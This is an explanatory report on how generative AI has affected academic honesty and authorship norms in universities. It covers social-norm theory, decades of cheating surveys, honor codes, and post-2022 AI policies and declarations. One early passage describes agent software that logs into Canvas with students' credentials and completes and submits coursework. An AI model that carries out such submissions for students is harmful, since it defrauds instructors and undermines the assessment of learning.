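# How generative AI has affected academic honesty and shared norms of authorship in universities

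## What norms of academic honesty are and what their erosion would look like

Academic honesty, which universities also call academic integrity, is the practice of doing one's own work and giving others credit for theirs. Universities depend on it because a degree certifies that its holder has learned something, and much of the evidence for that learning is work students do unsupervised. Since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, students have had easy access to generative AI, software that produces text, code or images on request. Many people have since said that universities are losing a shared understanding of what honest academic work is.

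In May 2026, Princeton University's faculty voted, with one member opposed, to have staff supervise in-class exams for the first time since 1893 (Bonette, *After 133 Years, Princeton Is Going Back to Proctoring Exams*, 2026). Two deans proposed the change. Jarrett and Gordin wrote in *Proctoring of In-Class Examinations* (2026) that students and teachers had asked for it because of their "perception that cheating on in-class exams has become widespread". This perception may be inaccurate, and students could share it while all still believing that cheating is wrong.

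That August, a committee at MIT (2026) made a broader version of the claim. It saw signs that AI was eroding the "social contract" between instructors and students, meaning a shared understanding of what education is for and what members of a university owe one another. It also saw signs that AI was challenging decades of community norms, including those of personal integrity. The committee drew on listening sessions and surveys at a single institution and did not try to measure how much the shared understanding had changed.

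### What AI can do with coursework in late 2026

The same committee judged that AI could give credible answers to almost any written assignment in MIT's undergraduate curriculum, including essays, math and science problems, proofs and programming. A student can paste in an assignment and have a complete answer in seconds or minutes.

A student who uses an AI agent, software that carries out a series of steps on its own, doesn't have to paste anything either. According to California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), faculty at California's community colleges reported that agents were logging in to Canvas, a widely used online classroom, with students' credentials and completing quizzes, discussions and assignments. The Korea Daily's *AI cheating agent* (2026) describes Silent Student, a subscription product that finds a student's assignments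 in Canvas, fills in the answers and submits them. It costs between $11.99 and $49.99 a month. In the company's demonstration, the software opened, completed and submitted a mock assignment in 3 minutes and 33 seconds, with all 8 graded items correct. For an essay, the student only has to approve the final text.

### Misconduct, authorship and honor codes

Academic misconduct means breaking a university's rules on honest work, whether or not anyone catches the student. A student who uses a chatbot in a course that allows it therefore commits no misconduct. Far more misconduct occurs than universities record.

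Plagiarism is presenting words or ideas from another source as one's own. Contract cheating is having someone else, often a paid writer, do one's assessed work. Bertram Gallant, Davis and Khan (2026), in *Academic Integrity in the Age of AI*, trace the definition of contract cheating to a 2006 paper by Clarke and Lancaster. They write that the industry grew up with the internet, that it is estimated to be worth billions of dollars, and that Australia, the UK, New Zealand and Ireland have since outlawed it.

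A chatbot's essay fits awkwardly under either heading. The text is usually new, so there may be no original for a marker to find, and the chatbot is not a person. Some universities have extended the older terms to cover it. According to The Korea Daily, Queen's University in Canada announced in May 2026 that it would count an assignment done entirely by AI as ghostwriting, even in courses that permit AI.

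All of these rules assume that students who put their names on coursework are claiming that it shows what they themselves know and can do. Someone who marks an essay wants to find out about the student, unlike someone who buys a novel and mainly wants it to be good. Bertram Gallant and colleagues note that universities have relied on written assignments as evidence of learning since the mid-1800s, and that this evidence becomes hard to use when students hide that a machine wrote some or all of the text. Their definition of academic integrity asks students to take responsibility for their work and to credit the work of others, including machines. A student can meet one of these demands without the other. For example, a student who openly states that a chatbot wrote the whole essay has given credit honestly but has handed in no evidence of having learned anything.

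Under an honor code, students pledge honesty and often agree to report one another in return for being trusted. According to Jarrett and Gordin's summary of Princeton's code, students attest on each exam that they have not violated it, and any student who suspects a violation must report it to a student-run committee. For 133 years the faculty treated this duty to report as a substitute for supervision.

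### How a social norm works

A university can set rules on its own authority, but whether students follow them in private depends partly on what they believe about each other. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri defines a social norm as a rule that people follow because they believe that others follow it and that others think they should follow it too. She calls the first belief an empirical expectation and the second a normative expectation.

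The full definition, from Bicchieri (2006), in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of the book *The Grammar of Society*, runs as follows. Take a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies to S, and prefers to conform to R in S on condition that

- (a) they believe that enough of P conforms to R in S, and
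- (b) they believe that enough of P expects them to conform.

Some people conform only under a stronger version of condition (b), in which they also believe that the others want them to conform and may punish or reward them. What counts as "enough" also varies, since each person has their own threshold and acts on whether they believe compliance has reached it.

Bicchieri calls people who meet this description conditional followers. Those who believe that the conditions hold, and so prefer to conform, are followers. A norm can therefore exist in a population that does not follow it. In this sense, a class has a norm of honest work if every student would gladly do honest work provided the others did, even if none of them believes that the others do.

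*Norms in the Wild*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of a later book by Bicchieri, contrasts social norms with moral rules, which some people follow whether or not they expect others to follow them or agree with them. A student who would never hand in a chatbot's essay, whatever the rest of the class did, is following a moral rule. Other students in the class may be honest only conditionally, and beliefs about classmates matter most for them.

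Bicchieri reserves the term "social norm" for situations in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. The standard model of such situations is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two students take a course in which each one's grade depends partly on how the other does. Each can do the problem set alone or use a forbidden chatbot. The table applies Bicchieri's payoffs and rankings to this case.

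| This student | The other student | Payoff to this student | Rank if only the payoff matters | Rank for a norm follower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own work | Own work | 3 | 2nd | 1st |
| Own work | Chatbot | 0 | 4th | 4th |
| Chatbot | Own work | 4 | 1st | 3rd |
| Chatbot | Chatbot | 1 | 3rd | 2nd |

A student who cares only about the payoff does better using the chatbot whatever the other student does, scoring 4 rather than 3, or 1 rather than 0. A norm follower does best by making the same choice as the other student, and so has to guess what that choice will be.

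The same thing can happen in a larger class. Imagine 30 students with a weekly take-home problem set who all think that handing in a chatbot's answers is wrong, and who all do their own work at first. Ten would do so no matter what. Another ten would do so as long as they believed that at least half the class did, and the last ten need to believe that at least four-fifths of the class, or 24 students, does. Then the class average jumps, a few jokes circulate in the group chat, and everyone wrongly guesses that a third of the class is using a chatbot. The last ten students now believe that only 20 of the 30 are honest, so they start using the chatbot themselves, which makes the guess true. If another rumor pushes the believed share of honest students below half, ten more will follow, and only ten will still be doing their own work. In a survey, all 30 would still sincerely say that handing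 in a chatbot's answers is wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, what people think they ought to do matches what they do only when they prefer to conform if others conform and believe that others will. People's expectations about what others do and what others approve of can conflict outside universities as well. In *Do the Right Thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) mention systemic corruption, where a person may know that others condemn bribery yet expect them to pay bribes.

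Students do most coursework out of one another's sight, which affects how such a norm would fail. Bicchieri hypothesizes that norms about private behavior may outlast other norms because nobody observes the breaches, but may then decay very quickly once the extent of the breaches becomes public. If this is correct, news reports about AI cheating could weaken the norm even if they exaggerate how common it is.

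### Five meanings of erosion

People who say that norms of academic honesty are eroding could mean any of five things. One can change while the others stay the same, as in the class of 30, and each needs its own kind of evidence. All of them require an earlier point of comparison, preferably from before November 2022, because a single survey can't show a trend.

Erosion most plainly means that a larger share of students break the rules, or that the same students break them more often. Asking similar students the same survey questions in different years would show this. Since some students will not admit to cheating, researchers also use indirect methods such as the list experiment, which estimates how common an act is without asking anyone to confess. A university's tally of misconduct cases is weaker evidence because it also depends on how hard staff look for cheating. The evidence also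 has to cover every kind of cheating, since students who used to copy from a friend may now copy from a chatbot, which increases AI cheating but not the total.

Erosion could also mean that fewer people think a given act is wrong. Evidence for this would come from surveys in which people rate how wrong a specific act is, such as handing in a chatbot's essay unchanged, with the act described the same way each year. A broad phrase like "using AI for an essay" covers anything from checking the spelling to writing the whole thing, so people may accept it more readily without having changed their minds about any particular act. For acts that were rare before 2022, researchers need an older equivalent, such as handing in an essay that a friend wrote.

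Erosion can also mean that people believe less strongly that others comply, which is a fall in what Bicchieri calls empirical expectations. The evidence would be students' estimates of how many of their classmates cheat, compared with the best available figures on how many do. The requests for supervision at Princeton are also evidence of this kind, since they reflect what students and teachers believed about other people's conduct. Surveys can also measure what students think their classmates disapprove of. These are normative expectations, which Bicchieri and Sontuoso, in *Game-theoretic accounts of norms*, class as second-order beliefs, or beliefs about what other people believe. A group can share mistaken beliefs of this kind, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, describes it as being "confidently mistaken" about where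 the group stands.

A norm may also weaken as people become less willing to report violations or enforce the rules. Evidence would include surveys asking students whether they would report a classmate, counts of the reports they file and sign, and figures on how often teachers pursue suspected misconduct. Fewer reports could also mean that students are less able to notice cheating. Jarrett and Gordin wrote that small devices had made cheating in exams harder for other students to see, and that fear of shaming on social media had reportedly deterred students from reporting openly. Only the fear affects willingness, and students who keep quiet out of fear may disapprove of cheating as strongly as ever. AACRAO's *Princeton Introduces Proctoring, Changing Century-Old Honor Code* quotes Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist at Princeton, as saying that students "felt they could not enforce the honor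 code any longer", which could have been due to either cause.

The last possibility is that people agree less on what the rule is. Under Bicchieri's definition, people must know that a rule exists and that it applies to their situation, so a norm can fail even if everyone is willing to comply. Researchers could detect this by giving students and staff the same list of acts, asking which ones break the rules, and measuring how far the answers differ. Variety in the rules is poor evidence by itself. MIT offers its instructors four sample policies, under which a course may prohibit generative AI, limit it to a supporting role, allow it freely or require it, and students could in principle know and follow all four. Stronger evidence would be students and their instructor describing the same course's rule differently. Such disagreement also makes violations harder to count. If a student uses a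 chatbot to outline an essay, believing that the course allows it, and the instructor believes that it does not, the student would report the essay as honest work in a survey and the instructor would report it as misconduct.

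## Cheating and honor codes before chatbots, 1960s to 2022

American educators worried about cheating long before generative AI. The Harvard Crimson's *Frequent Cheating Found in Colleges* reported on a survey for a national conference on higher education in 1957, in which at least 40% of students at large colleges admitted to cheating frequently, with "no sense of wrong-doing".

William Bowers carried out the first large study of student cheating in 1963 and published it the following year. He asked almost 6,000 students on 99 US campuses which dishonest acts they had committed, and more than three-quarters admitted to at least one. Donald McCabe, a professor of management at Rutgers University, took up the work in 1990 and surveyed over 100,000 students in the decades that followed. He also co-founded the International Center for Academic Integrity (ICAI), whose *Facts & Statistics* reports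 that more than 60% of the university students in his surveys admitted to some form of cheating.

McCabe's questionnaires list specific acts, such as copying from another student during an exam, and students report how often they have done each one. Of the 28 acts on his later lists, 12 came directly from Bowers. *Assessing Academic Integrity*, by Anderman, Bertram Gallant and colleagues, describes a 2020 revision in which students report only on the past 12 months. Students who have never done something can say whether they ever had the opportunity.

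### Changes in cheating from 1963 to 2013

McCabe and Bowers (1994), in *Academic Dishonesty Among Males in College*, compared what male students admitted in 1963 and 1991, and concluded that media reports of dramatic increases in cheating might well be unfounded. Schulman, in *Cheating Themselves*, writes that in McCabe's next survey, in 1993, two in three students admitted to some dishonesty, only slightly more than in 1963. But the share who had worked together on an assignment after the professor had forbidden it rose from 11% to 49%. McCabe also found that the share who had copied from another student in an exam doubled, from 26% to 52%.

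The Minnesota Daily reported a much steeper overall rise at nine universities that McCabe surveyed, from 39% in 1963 to 64% in 1993. The two accounts probably count different acts. Schulman's examples of dishonesty are plagiarism and padding a bibliography, which both involve written work, while a 25-point rise is closer to the figures for exams.

Students admitted to less cheating after 2000. *Cheating and Honor* (McCabe, 2024), a reissued chapter on McCabe's surveys from 2002 to 2013, describes a general fall in plagiarism, other cheating on written work and copying during tests. Students also judged some of these acts more harshly. The share who regarded copying small amounts of text from the internet as trivial or not cheating at all fell from 43% in 2002–03 to 33% ten years later. McCabe called this combination of less admitted cheating and harsher judgment probably the most surprising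 conclusion of his work.

He also said the fall might reflect his surveys' move from paper to the internet, since students who feared that someone could trace their answers may have admitted to less cheating. He had already told The Observer in 2005 that students questioned whether his online survey was anonymous (*Research examines cheating*).

Separate surveys can't be combined into one trend because their methods differ. Researchers disagree about what to count, and Yu (2019), in *What Contributes to College Students Cheating*, cites earlier reviewers who suspected that the broadest definitions produce the highest rates. Students also have more cheating to report when asked about a whole degree than about one year. Most studies cover only one or two campuses. Lambert (2005) lists surveys in which the share of students admitting some dishonesty ranges from 49% to over 70%, and according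 to Roberts-Cady, a review of 48 North American studies from 1970 to 1996 found an average of 70.4%.

Surveys in New Zealand show how misleading such comparisons can be. About 77% of undergraduates in a 2012 survey and 76% in a 2017 survey admitted to at least one of eight kinds of misconduct. In a 2022 survey that listed 27 kinds, only 65% did. A longer list should normally produce a higher figure, so the drop may reflect which students answered and how researchers worded the questions more than any change in conduct.

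Repeating the same questions at the same university avoids some of these problems, but few researchers have done it for long. Vandehey, Diekhoff and LaBeff, in *College Cheating*, used one questionnaire at one university in 1984, 1994 and 2004, and knew of no other program that had done this for as long. Researchers at Western Sydney University began their own series in 2004. Repeated figures don't always move in one direction. At Stanford, the share of students who had seen cheating in an exam more than once was 11% in 1961, 41% in 1976 and 20% in 2003, according to Stanford Magazine's *Honor, Then and Now* (2012), which warns that response rates and questionnaires differed.

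### The influence of classmates

McCabe and Linda Klebe Trevino, a management scholar, wanted to know why some campuses had less cheating than others. In 1990–91 they surveyed 6,096 students at 31 US colleges and universities about nine dishonest acts. They began with 33 institutions that had taken part in a 1988 conference on honor systems at Princeton, and 14 institutions with honor codes eventually agreed to join. They published the results in 1993 in an article later reprinted as *Academic dishonesty* (2017).

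Students at the colleges with honor codes admitted to less cheating. But the strongest predictor of cheating, by a wide margin, was whether students thought their peers cheated. McCabe and Trevino, quoted by Schulman, suggested that seeing others cheat may provide "a kind of normative support for cheating" and may also make honest students feel that they are at a disadvantage. Both explanations fit Bicchieri's account of conditional followers.

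Bowers had found something similar in 1963, though he asked students how strongly they thought their peers disapproved of cheating. Those who thought the disapproval was weak were three times as likely to cheat as those who thought it was strong.

Neither result proves that peers cause cheating. Carrell, Malmstrom and West (2008), in *Peer Effects in Academic Cheating*, point out that McCabe and Trevino could not separate the group's effect on a student from the student's effect on the group. Students inclined to cheat may also choose each other as friends, and would then behave alike even without any influence. Cheaters may also assume that everyone else is like them. In a 2001 study by Jordan, cheaters estimated that 31% of their peers cheated, while non-cheaters estimated 21%.

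Carrell and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of peers on cheating at the three main US military academies. They used anonymous questionnaires that Malmstrom had mailed to graduates of the classes of 1959 to 2002, which drew 2,060 replies, a response rate of 42%. The researchers looked at how many members of each four-year group of classes had cheated in high school, before their academy classmates could have influenced them. They estimated that each additional high school cheater led to 0.33 to 0.47 additional cheaters at the academy.

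In a separate calculation, they estimated that each additional cheater at the academy led to between 0.61 and 0.75 more. These effects can build on each other, as in the imagined class of 30. If each cheater leads to about two-thirds of another, the total is 1 + 0.67 + 0.45 + 0.30 and so on, which approaches three. Carrell and colleagues treat this as an upper limit, which a class would reach only if the whole chain of influence played out. Their evidence is stronger than a simple correlation, but it comes from unusual institutions with strict honor codes and leaves out everyone who failed to graduate.

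Henslee, Settles and colleagues, in *Students' Perceptions of Self and Peers Predict Self-Reports of Cheating* (2025), tested the same link among 703 engineering students about three weeks into their first semester at Missouri University of Science and Technology. They don't give the year of the survey but say it preceded the most recent developments in AI. Students reported whether they had ever cheated and rated how common cheating was at a university like theirs, from 0 (never happens) to 100 (everyone cheats). The average rating was 36, and 80% of the students said they had never cheated.

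With the other factors in the model held constant, students whose rating was one standard deviation (about 22 points) higher had 71% higher odds of saying they had cheated. For an otherwise average student, this raises the predicted chance from about 18% to about 27%.

Beliefs about plagiarism did not follow this pattern. Among students who considered themselves highly ethical, those who thought plagiarism was common were less likely to report having cheated. Henslee and colleagues suggest that a strong sense of ethics may override the influence of peers. If so, these students treat honesty as a moral rule rather than a social norm. But the students had only just arrived at university, so they may have known little about their new classmates, and many of those who admitted to cheating may have been thinking of high school.

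### How honor codes work and whether they reduce cheating

Students under an honor code sign a pledge, either once on arrival or on each piece of work. Staff leave the room during exams, and students who see a classmate cheating have some duty to report it. A student-run panel hears cases and often has a say in the penalty. Few codes have all four of these features in full, so McCabe counted a college as having an honor code if it had at least two of them and some elements of a third.

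McCabe and Trevino thought that a code might work partly by defining cheating clearly, which makes it harder for students to persuade themselves that what they are doing is allowed. A code could also change what students expect of each other, because each knows the others have made the same promise. McCabe, who had been a student at Princeton in the early 1960s, also suspected from his classmates' recollections that many of them had complied mainly because they feared expulsion.

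Most comparisons find less cheating at colleges with honor codes. Bowers found this, as did McCabe and Trevino for the acts they asked about. In 2005, McCabe and Gary Pavela reported on more than 12,000 students at 48 campuses. The campuses with codes had up to 50% less cheating on tests and between a quarter and a third less on written assignments.

Students choose where to study, however, which weakens all of these comparisons. McCabe believed that codes attracted honest students and that students with strong pro-cheating attitudes sought out colleges without them. A code college could therefore have less cheating even if its code had no effect. The colleges in the 1990–91 study had also volunteered, many after attending a conference on honor systems, so they may have taken their codes more seriously than most. And students who have signed a pledge may be more reluctant to admit breaking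 it, so codes could lower reported cheating more than actual cheating.

In the survey of military academy graduates by Carrell and colleagues, 53% said that they had cheated in high school, but only 17% said that they had cheated at their academy. The academies therefore had not simply admitted people who had never cheated. The drop does not show that the honor code reduced cheating, since the students were also older and could lose a free education and a career if they were caught.

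Traditional honor codes require students to report cheating, and this seems to be their weakest part. Kansas State University's *Student Academic Dishonesty Survey Preliminary Report* includes figures from a 1999 survey in which McCabe asked students what they would do if they saw someone cheating on a major test. At colleges with honor codes, 30% said they would report the person, compared with 13% at other colleges. If the cheater was a friend, the figures fell to 6% and 2%.

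By 2005, McCabe no longer thought that honor codes were the main explanation for cheating. He told The Observer that he had been wrong to be "a great believer" in them as the explanation on every campus. He now put more weight on a school's "cheating culture", which includes how students perceive dishonesty. He still favored honor codes, but on this view a code helps mainly when it changes what students think and expect.

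### New Zealand just before ChatGPT

The best evidence on student conduct just before ChatGPT comes from New Zealand. Stephens, Absolum and colleagues (2024) surveyed 4,493 undergraduates at seven institutions in the second half of 2022 for *Academic Misconduct Among Undergraduates Across Aotearoa*, using an adapted version of McCabe's questionnaire. They finished collecting answers just before ChatGPT's release in November. Almost two-thirds of the students admitted to at least one form of misconduct in the previous 12 months.

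| Act in the previous 12 months | Share who admitted it |
|---|---|
| At least one of the 27 acts listed | 64.8% |
| Working with others on an assignment meant to be individual | 30.3% |
| Listing sources they had not used or read | 21.2% |
| Copying or paraphrasing a few sentences or more without citation | 20.2% |
| Working with others on an individual exam or test, including open-book ones | 18.3% |
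| Using AI, such as a text generator, to do academic work and submitting it as their own | 14.8% |
| Submitting someone else's work without that person's knowledge | 14.2% |
| Communicating with other students during an exam when this was forbidden | 11.2% |
| Having someone impersonate them in an exam or other graded work | 4.9% |
| Getting or paying someone else to do their work | 0.9% |

The 14.8% figure for AI means that students were using it in coursework before ChatGPT. It's hard to know exactly what they had done, because the question mentioned text generators only as an example, and some students may have had grammar checkers or other writing aids in mind. Stephens said in Times Higher Education's *Two-thirds of New Zealand undergraduates admit to cheating* (2024) that the share had "certainly" doubled or tripled since the survey, but this was a guess.

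The figure of two in three also calls for caution. Only 15.6% of students responded at the average institution, and the share admitting misconduct ranged from 39% to 73% across institutions. Stephens and colleagues removed students who said they had answered dishonestly, but this can't correct for those who lied without admitting it. A student who once padded a bibliography also counts the same in the total as one who sent an impostor to an exam.

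Fewer than 1% of students in these results reported contract cheating, which means getting someone else to do their work, whether for pay or as a favor from a friend or relative. The true figure is probably higher, because students have more reason to hide an act that could get them expelled. Still, many more students admitted to taking another person's work without permission, which suggests the essay industry accounted for only a small part of the copied work universities received.

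The pandemic also created opportunities to cheat, because universities moved exams online and some let students take them at home with nobody watching. Stephens called such exams a form of "assessment malpractice" that set students up to cheat. These conditions may partly explain why 18.3% of respondents had worked with others on an individual exam or test, but the question did not separate remote exams from classroom exams.

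These figures also don't show whether the pandemic increased cheating. Inside Higher Ed reported that nearly a third of undergraduates in an ICAI survey from March 2020, just as campuses were closing, had cheated on an exam. That figure covers every kind of exam cheating among American students, while the New Zealand survey counted particular acts separately.

### What students believed in late 2022

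Students who cheated before ChatGPT often thought it was wrong. In a 1997 survey at Santa Clara University in California, which Schulman describes, 83% of students admitted to some form of cheating, but only 23% said it could be justified. Many made exceptions for themselves, for example because the work seemed meaningless or because "everybody does it". Still, Jensen, Arnett and colleagues (2002), in *It's wrong, but everybody does it*, found that high school and college students who judged cheating leniently were more likely to cheat.

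The New Zealand students held similar views in 2022. They tended to agree that their friends would be upset or disappointed if they cheated, averaging 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 5. When asked how often they had observed or directly known of five kinds of cheating, they gave an average answer between "never" and "once". Their own moral judgments were milder. They rated a set of dishonest acts 3.2 on average, on a scale from 1 (not at all wrong) to 5 (completely wrong).

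As in the earlier American studies, students' cheating was related to their beliefs about their peers. Students who had seen more cheating admitted to more of it themselves, with a correlation of 0.49 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Anderman and colleagues had found almost the same correlation, 0.48, among North American students in 2020. Students who thought cheating was more wrong did less of it, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.33.

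Universities in late 2022 therefore had a shared ethos of honesty, though students followed it loosely. Most students expected their friends to disapprove of cheating, and very few admitted to handing their work over to someone else. But nearly a third had worked together when told to work alone, and a fifth had copied text without citing it. These students often broke minor rules, though they generally believed they shouldn't, and they are the baseline for any claim that AI has eroded academic honesty.

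## New rules on who counts as the author, 2022 to 2024

Some students were already using AI in their coursework when ChatGPT appeared, but university rules rarely mentioned such tools. *Mapping the Authorized Boundary* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Perkins and Roe examined 142 policies and found that the existing language on academic integrity seldom covered generative AI.

University rules against plagiarism usually defined it as taking another person's work. In December 2022, Oxford still defined it as "presenting someone else's work or ideas as your own", according to one department's copy of the university's *Plagiarism* page. A student could argue that this definition didn't cover a chatbot's text, because it wasn't another person's work.

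The University of Oxford has since changed "someone else's work or ideas" to "work or ideas from another source" in its definition of plagiarism. The definition on its current *Plagiarism* page also covers "material generated wholly or in part through use of artificial intelligence", unless the university has authorized AI for that assessment in advance.

Under the old wording, a student who fully acknowledged a borrowed passage had not plagiarized it. Acknowledgment alone is no longer enough when the material comes from AI. According to Bodleian Libraries' *University policies*, Oxford students must cite AI content as they would a book, but they may use AI in an assessment only with prior authorization or as an agreed adjustment for a disability.

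Other rules do not depend on whom the student copied from. A University of Cambridge department requires students to be "authors of their own work" and treats AI-generated content as misconduct because it is not original work. The phrase "your own work" is common but vague. In Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026), which draws on a survey and focus groups, UK students understood it in at least five ways. Some thought the ideas had to be theirs, while others thought the writing did.

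### From bans to permission

Several universities reacted to ChatGPT by banning it. In January 2023, Sciences Po in Paris prohibited students from using it for written work or presentations "without transparent referencing", except in a course under a teacher's supervision. According to Lincoln Daily News' *Top French university bans use of ChatGPT to prevent plagiarism*, penalties could include exclusion from French higher education, though Sciences Po did not explain how it would track use.

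The University of Hong Kong followed in February. It barred AI tools from coursework, assessments and classes, and planned to treat suspected violations as plagiarism, according to the South China Morning Post's *University of Hong Kong temporarily bans students from using ChatGPT*. Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong Education University approves use of ChatGPT in coursework* (2023) reported that the Education University had allowed ChatGPT in coursework by late March, while the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology left the decision to individual teachers. The University of Hong Kong also let instructors make exceptions to its ban.

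That ban lasted about six months. The university dropped it in August 2023 after a trial among staff. Its vice-president for teaching and learning, Ian Holliday, said the trial had shown that people could use AI tools fairly (RTHK's *HKU drops ban on students using AI tools* (2023)).

The Russell Group, an association of 24 research-intensive UK universities, committed its members to teaching with AI in its *Principles on the use of generative AI tools in education* (2023), published that July. The universities agreed to help students and staff become AI-literate, equip staff to guide students, adapt teaching and assessment, uphold academic integrity and share what they learned. They also wanted students to be able to ask about specific uses without fear of punishment. Scientific Computing World reported that all 24 had already reviewed their conduct policies.

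The principles set no common limit on what students could do with AI. The universities encouraged departments to adapt the rules to their own subjects. In a 2024 analysis, Atkinson-Toal found that Russell Group policies still ranged from blanket bans to frameworks designed to support AI use.

Allowing AI with conditions has since become the most common policy. Ansari (2026), in *From Policing Provenance to Designing for Evidence*, coded 55 policy documents, about 10 of them from publishers and editorial bodies. Twenty-four permitted AI within limits by default, 14 left the decision to staff and only 4, including Oxford's and Stanford's, prohibited it. The sample leans heavily toward the UK and includes several documents from some universities, so these figures don't show how common each rule is worldwide. Individual teachers seem to have moved in the same direction. Times Higher Education's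 *Academics moving away from outright bans of AI, study finds* (2026) describes an analysis of more than 30,000 US courses, which found that instructors increasingly allowed AI for certain tasks.

### The same act under different rules

Many universities gave instructors the final say. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Higher Education* (2024) found that 65 of the 116 US research universities it studied supplied sample syllabus wording, often with versions to "embrace", "limit" or "prohibit" AI. For *Wording Matters* (2026), Mehreen, Yuan and colleagues collected 694 policy and guidance documents from 101 highly ranked US universities. All 101 had at least one passage telling students to check with their instructor before using AI.

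Amy Dittmar, the provost of Rice University in Texas, explained the reasoning in GovTech's *Differing Rules on AI Use Confuse Texas College Students, Staff* (2025). She said that faculty know what a course should teach, and that AI can help or hinder that learning depending on how students use it. For example, using a chatbot to write code may defeat the purpose of a first programming course but save time in a biology course that only needs a graph.

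The cost is that students have to switch rules several times a week. Take an imagined student who asks a chatbot to outline an essay in each of three courses:

| Day | Course | Instructor's rule | Asking a chatbot for an outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Business writing | Students must get an outline from a chatbot and criticize it | Required |
| Wednesday | Sociology | Students may use AI to plan, if they declare it | Allowed |
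| Friday | History | No AI at any stage | Forbidden |

Some institutions divide AI use into three categories. At the University of Wollongong's college in Hong Kong, one of Ansari's examples, AI use can be prohibited, somewhat permitted or expected.

Some students face different AI rules in different classes. Ava Romero, a freshman at the University of Houston, told the Houston Chronicle that she could use approved tools in English and government as long as detection software attributed no more than 20% of her text to AI. Her history professor banned AI entirely. In The Northerner's *AI debate at NKU leaves students caught in the middle* (2025), a Northern Kentucky University student said that one professor allowed ChatGPT for brainstorming and another counted any contact with AI as plagiarism.

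Students face another difficulty when an instructor says nothing about AI, because the university's default then applies, if it has one. *Silent on Code?* (2026) compared 13 Canadian polytechnics with 14 universities. Eight of the polytechnics and four of the universities stated that students may not use AI without the instructor's permission, while McGill University stated that nobody should assume any default.

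Asking staff doesn't always help either. One student in Wonkhe's focus groups emailed her department about an assignment and was told to ask the academic integrity lead. The lead also ran the module, and when she asked him, he told her to ask the academic integrity lead. She gave up and stayed awake all night doing the assignment without AI.

### Bans, scales and declarations

A ban on any use of AI depends on a definition of what counts as AI. Oxford includes spelling and grammar checkers in its examples of AI that disabled students may use as an agreed adjustment. Read literally, the rule could therefore prevent other students from using a grammar checker without permission.

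Graded scales replace the single line with several. Some are simple, such as the University of East Anglia's lists of "green light" and "red light" uses. ZHAW, a Swiss university of applied sciences, has nine levels, from "AI-free" to "AI-produced". The best-known scale is the AI Assessment Scale by Perkins, Furze and colleagues, whose original version *Comprehensive AI Assessment Framework* (2024) describes. An instructor picks one of five levels for each assignment:

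| Level | What the student may do |
|---|---|
| 1. No AI | Complete the work without any AI |
| 2. Ideas and structure | Use AI to brainstorm and plan, but submit no AI-generated content |
| 3. Editing | Use AI to improve text the student has written, but not to create new content |
| 4. Completing tasks | Use AI for specified parts of the work and evaluate the results |
| 5. Full AI | Use AI throughout, without having to identify which content it generated |

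A student who pastes a finished draft into a chatbot, asks for clearer sentences and submits the result breaks the rules at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. At the top level, students need not mark which passages came from a machine, whereas Oxford's rules require credit for AI use.

The middle levels are hard to enforce because a marker who sees only the finished essay can't tell whether the student stopped at brainstorming. Ansari argues that a limit on AI use in unsupervised work is weak unless the teacher also checks what the student understands, for example in an oral exam. Curtis, whose work Ansari discusses, defends limited use as an essential option between a ban and complete freedom, and would enforce it with several kinds of evidence, including imperfect AI detectors.

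An AI declaration is an author's statement of whether and how they used AI. Mehreen and colleagues found disclosure rules at 96 of the 101 universities they studied. Some universities accept a general statement, while Hong Kong Metropolitan University and ZHAW ask for a list of every tool and its purpose. The University of Toronto asks for an appendix of prompts and outputs.

Micallef and Petrovska (2026), in *Structuring Transparency*, object to forms with a single checkbox, because a tick could mean that a chatbot suggested a title or wrote the whole essay. Their form for written work at Swansea University has six categories, including planning, generating text and polishing. For each, students report minor, moderate or extensive use and give example prompts. Micallef and Petrovska have not yet tested whether students answer this form more honestly.

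### Whether students declare their use

The most widely cited evidence comes from King's Business School in London, where the coursework coversheet included a compulsory AI declaration. In a study published in 2025, Chahna Gonsalves found that 74% of students did not complete it. In interviews, students mentioned fear of academic consequences, unclear guidance, uneven enforcement and peer influence. Some felt that declaring AI use was like admitting to plagiarism.

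Students who left the form blank were not necessarily lying, since some may have skipped the question because they had not used AI. Later accounts blur this difference. Micallef and Petrovska write that 74% did not complete the declaration, whereas Loughborough University says they failed to declare AI use. In a smaller survey at a Brazilian law faculty, cited by Ansari, the question was more direct, and 71% of 94 students said they did not indicate in their work when they had used AI.

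If most students leave the declaration form blank, a blank form is weak evidence about any one of them. Yet *What UK university AI policies actually do* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes a University of Liverpool policy under which a student who refuses to declare "may be attempting to hide" that the work is not their own. Declaring can also be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, which conditional followers abandon once they believe their classmates leave the form blank.

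Students who fill in the form may still leave out their most important uses of AI. Maguire and colleagues, whose work Micallef and Petrovska summarize, analyzed declarations on a UK cybersecurity course and found that many students listed editing and proofreading, but few described how AI had shaped their reasoning. Some forms also encourage false answers. One postgraduate in Wonkhe's focus groups had a tutor who encouraged using AI as a guide, but the student then had to sign a statement that they had not used it.

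Rewards may encourage more disclosure than threats do. *Code Is Cheap. Show Me the Talk* (2026) describes a data visualization course that gave extra credit for disclosing AI use. Teams reported some use in 25 of 38 submissions for the first assignment and 17 of 39 for the second. The instructors noted that the extra credit may have raised both figures. The course had no comparison group, so the size of any effect is unknown, as is whether every team that used AI reported it.

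The wording of a rule may also affect whether students disclose their use of AI. Mehreen and colleagues interviewed 20 students and 20 faculty members and concluded that calling it dishonest to pass off AI content as one's own can make students hide their use. Rules that hold students accountable for errors and bias in AI content can encourage openness. The study collected accounts of how people react to wording but did not measure how many students then declared their use.

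In a survey reported in *Exploring Student Perception on Gen AI Adoption in Higher Education* (2026), 46.1% of students agreed that universities should require declarations of AI-generated content, 35% were neutral and 18.9% disagreed. But the paper also points out a basic weakness of self-reporting, since students who use AI within the rules are more likely to declare it than those who misuse it.

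### Authorship in scholarly journals

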